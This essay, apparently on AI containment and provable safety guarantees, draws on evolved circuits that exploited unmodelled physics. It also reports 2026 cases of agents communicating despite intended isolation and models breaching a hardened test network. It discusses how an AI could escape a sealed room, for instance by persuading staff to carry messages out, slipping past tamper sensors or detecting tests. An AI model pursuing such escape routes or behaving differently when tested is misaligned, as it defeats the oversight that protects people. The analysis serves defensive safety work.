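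Suppose a machine accepts 10,000 commands, and one of them switches off a safety cut-out because of an unnoticed fault. If ordinary users send every command equally often, one use in 10,000 goes wrong, and engineers can estimate that rate accurately from records of a million uses. Now suppose an AI system operates the machine, gains something by switching off the cut-out, and can tell when it has succeeded. It needs at most 10,000 tries to find the command, and can then send it every time. The chance of failure per use has risen from 0.0001 to 1, although the machine has not changed. The records would be even more misleading if ordinary users never sent that command, because they would show no failures.

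Partial clues make a search much faster. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations, so opening it by trying one a second would take about 160 years on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 100 tries are enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several reasons why a good record in tests may not last. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. An AI system might also detect tests and behave differently in them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend assuming that conditions will change after testing, partly because powerful AI systems will create new situations.

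### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Even a search with no intelligent opponent behind it can find physical effects that designers left out. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a simple program to search for a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip consisted of small logic cells, and a string of bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson used 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

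The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The task would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each onto the chip, played the tones and measured how much the average output differed between tones. It then produced 50 new strings, mostly by combining and slightly altering the better ones, and repeated the process. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit showed no visible errors.

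There are about 10^542 possible strings of 1,800 bits, and the program tried at most 250,000 of them in 5,000 rounds, so random guessing would have been hopeless. The program succeeded because the score rewarded small improvements. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the search had failed.

Thompson then held cells at fixed values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Only 32 mattered, and some of those had no connected path to the output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet the circuit worked badly without it. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

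The chip's designers meant each cell to work as a logic gate, with an output of 0 or 1. That description is a hedged law, which holds as long as engineers follow certain rules, such as using a clock to keep the cells in step and limiting how parts of the circuit affect one another. Thompson explains that engineers need these rules because nobody can design a circuit by solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon. The search did not follow the rules, so it could use behaviour that the logical description omits.

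The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures that had occurred during the search, but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. So a trick that gets around a designer's assumptions can itself depend on stable conditions, and one defence is to keep changing them. But the search took only another 100 rounds, or about seven hours at five seconds per circuit, to produce a perfect circuit in the new place.

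### An oscillator that became a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar experiment with ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The goal was a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillation is unlikely to arise by chance in a network of transistors, so the score also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started.

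Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits that scored well were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers rather than oscillating stably. These signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Nobody had planned to include a radio receiver, and the score did not depend on whether a circuit generated its signal or picked it up.

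Other circuits depended on laboratory equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because a small current flowed to earth through it. Others stopped working when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged, even though the researchers had filtered the power supply.

When the researchers simulated one of the successful oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, it did not oscillate. But a circuit that relied on the oscilloscope did work in simulation once they included the oscilloscope as a resistance. That circuit's behaviour followed from ordinary physics, and their model had left out something relevant. This fits the view that the gap lies in people's descriptions of a situation rather than in the laws.

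These experiments are strong evidence that a search can exploit unmodelled physics, but weaker evidence that an AI system would use such physics to escape from a sealed room. Both searches tested real hardware thousands of times and got a score after every test. A system in a sealed room might get little or no feedback about what was leaving the room. But it could reason about physics, which Thompson's program could not.

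### AI agents in 2026

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two models had broken into a hardened test network in every completed run.

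The December test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra had its safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Both results concern ordinary security measures, not formal proofs, so they do not refute the idea of a proven guarantee. But such a guarantee might assume isolation, and the agents' own actions made that assumption false.

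### Finding the gaps first

The same abilities help people who protect systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered approved defenders a version of one of its models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Defenders also have advantages over an attacker because they can study the full design, search for flaws before anyone uses the device, and repair what they find.

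How much this helps depends on how thorough the defenders are. Suppose a device has 20 gaps and defenders have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one independently. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If they have a 99 per cent chance of finding each gap, the chance of finding all 20 rises to about 82 per cent. An attacker may also miss the remaining gaps, especially if both sides use similar methods, but needs to find only one.

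Gaps in hardware are usually harder to repair than gaps in software. In Rowhammer, for example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip changes the values in another, and attackers have found ways around several of the fixes. Omohundro has suggested modelling the chip's physics well enough to identify every dangerous pattern of use, then automatically rewriting programs to avoid those patterns. That would close the whole class of gaps, provided the model included all the relevant physics.

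The tamper sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed can also make a shield fail safe. If a DNA synthesis machine needs secret keys to run, setting off the sensors erases the keys and stops the machine, so an attacker has to get in without setting them off. An adaptive attacker will look for a method that the sensors miss, so the chance of an undetected break-in should not be estimated by multiplying the usual rate of break-ins by the usual rate at which sensors miss them. Sensors on the wires between Thompson's cells, for example, would not have detected an influence that travelled through the power supply.

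To fail safe, a device also needs a safe state it can switch to. A DNA machine can just stop, but a car on a motorway cannot safely shut down its brakes. If a false alarm disables a device, an attacker can disable it by triggering a false alarm.

### Guarantees that cover every action

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs that hold for all inputs, not only the expected ones. Engineers then do not need to know π(u), because the proof covers every action, however likely the system is to take it. The guarantee still assumes that the world model allows for everything each action could lead to. Searching cannot make this assumption false, though it can reveal that it was false from the start. If the system can alter its own hardware, the model has to include that among the system's actions.

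This is a real improvement, and it works best when the limit is simple. Suppose a robot arm gets all its power from a 12-volt supply through a fuse that blows at 5 amperes. Apart from brief surges before the fuse blows, the arm cannot draw more than

12 × 5 = 60 watts,

whatever commands the software sends. Nobody has to predict the commands or understand the software.

The proof still depends on the fuse working as specified and on the arm being unable to reach another power source. An engineer can check both, though experience with fuses comes mostly from machines that were not trying to bypass them.

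It also assumes that limiting power is enough to prevent harm. The arm could use 60 watts to raise a 10-kilogram weight by a metre in under two seconds, which takes 98 joules. If the weight then falls and stops within a hundredth of a second of landing, it delivers energy at nearly 10,000 watts. The arm would stay within its electrical power limit throughout, but the weight could badly hurt somebody under it. Engineers would need a different specification to rule this out, such as a limit on stored energy or a barrier that keeps people away.

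The most difficult assumption is that the model includes every kind of effect the system can have. "Every action" can only mean every action the model describes. Bird and Layzell make a similar point about simulations, in which the experimenter decides beforehand which parts of the surroundings can affect a device. They argue that a simulated search therefore could not have discovered a new kind of sensor, whereas the real circuits did when they picked up radio waves. A proof about the programmed connections between their transistors could have covered every switch setting without accounting for radio waves.

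Engineers must also decide which people and systems the guarantee protects against. Anderson and Bond recount that the inventors of one early security protocol claimed only to protect honest insiders from dishonest outsiders. Other researchers later found that old messages could be replayed, which led to a debate about whether protocols should also guard against dishonest or careless insiders. The sealed room's insiders include its staff, and a proof that no signal can pass through the walls does not cover an employee whom the AI system persuades to carry a message out.

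Finally, a proof about one system may not hold for several acting together. If ten robot arms each draw up to 60 watts, together they can draw up to 600. Engineers can allow for that by adding up the limits, but other effects are not simple sums. Two arms can lift and turn an object that neither could hold alone, so a proof that covers every action of each arm separately can miss what they do jointly.
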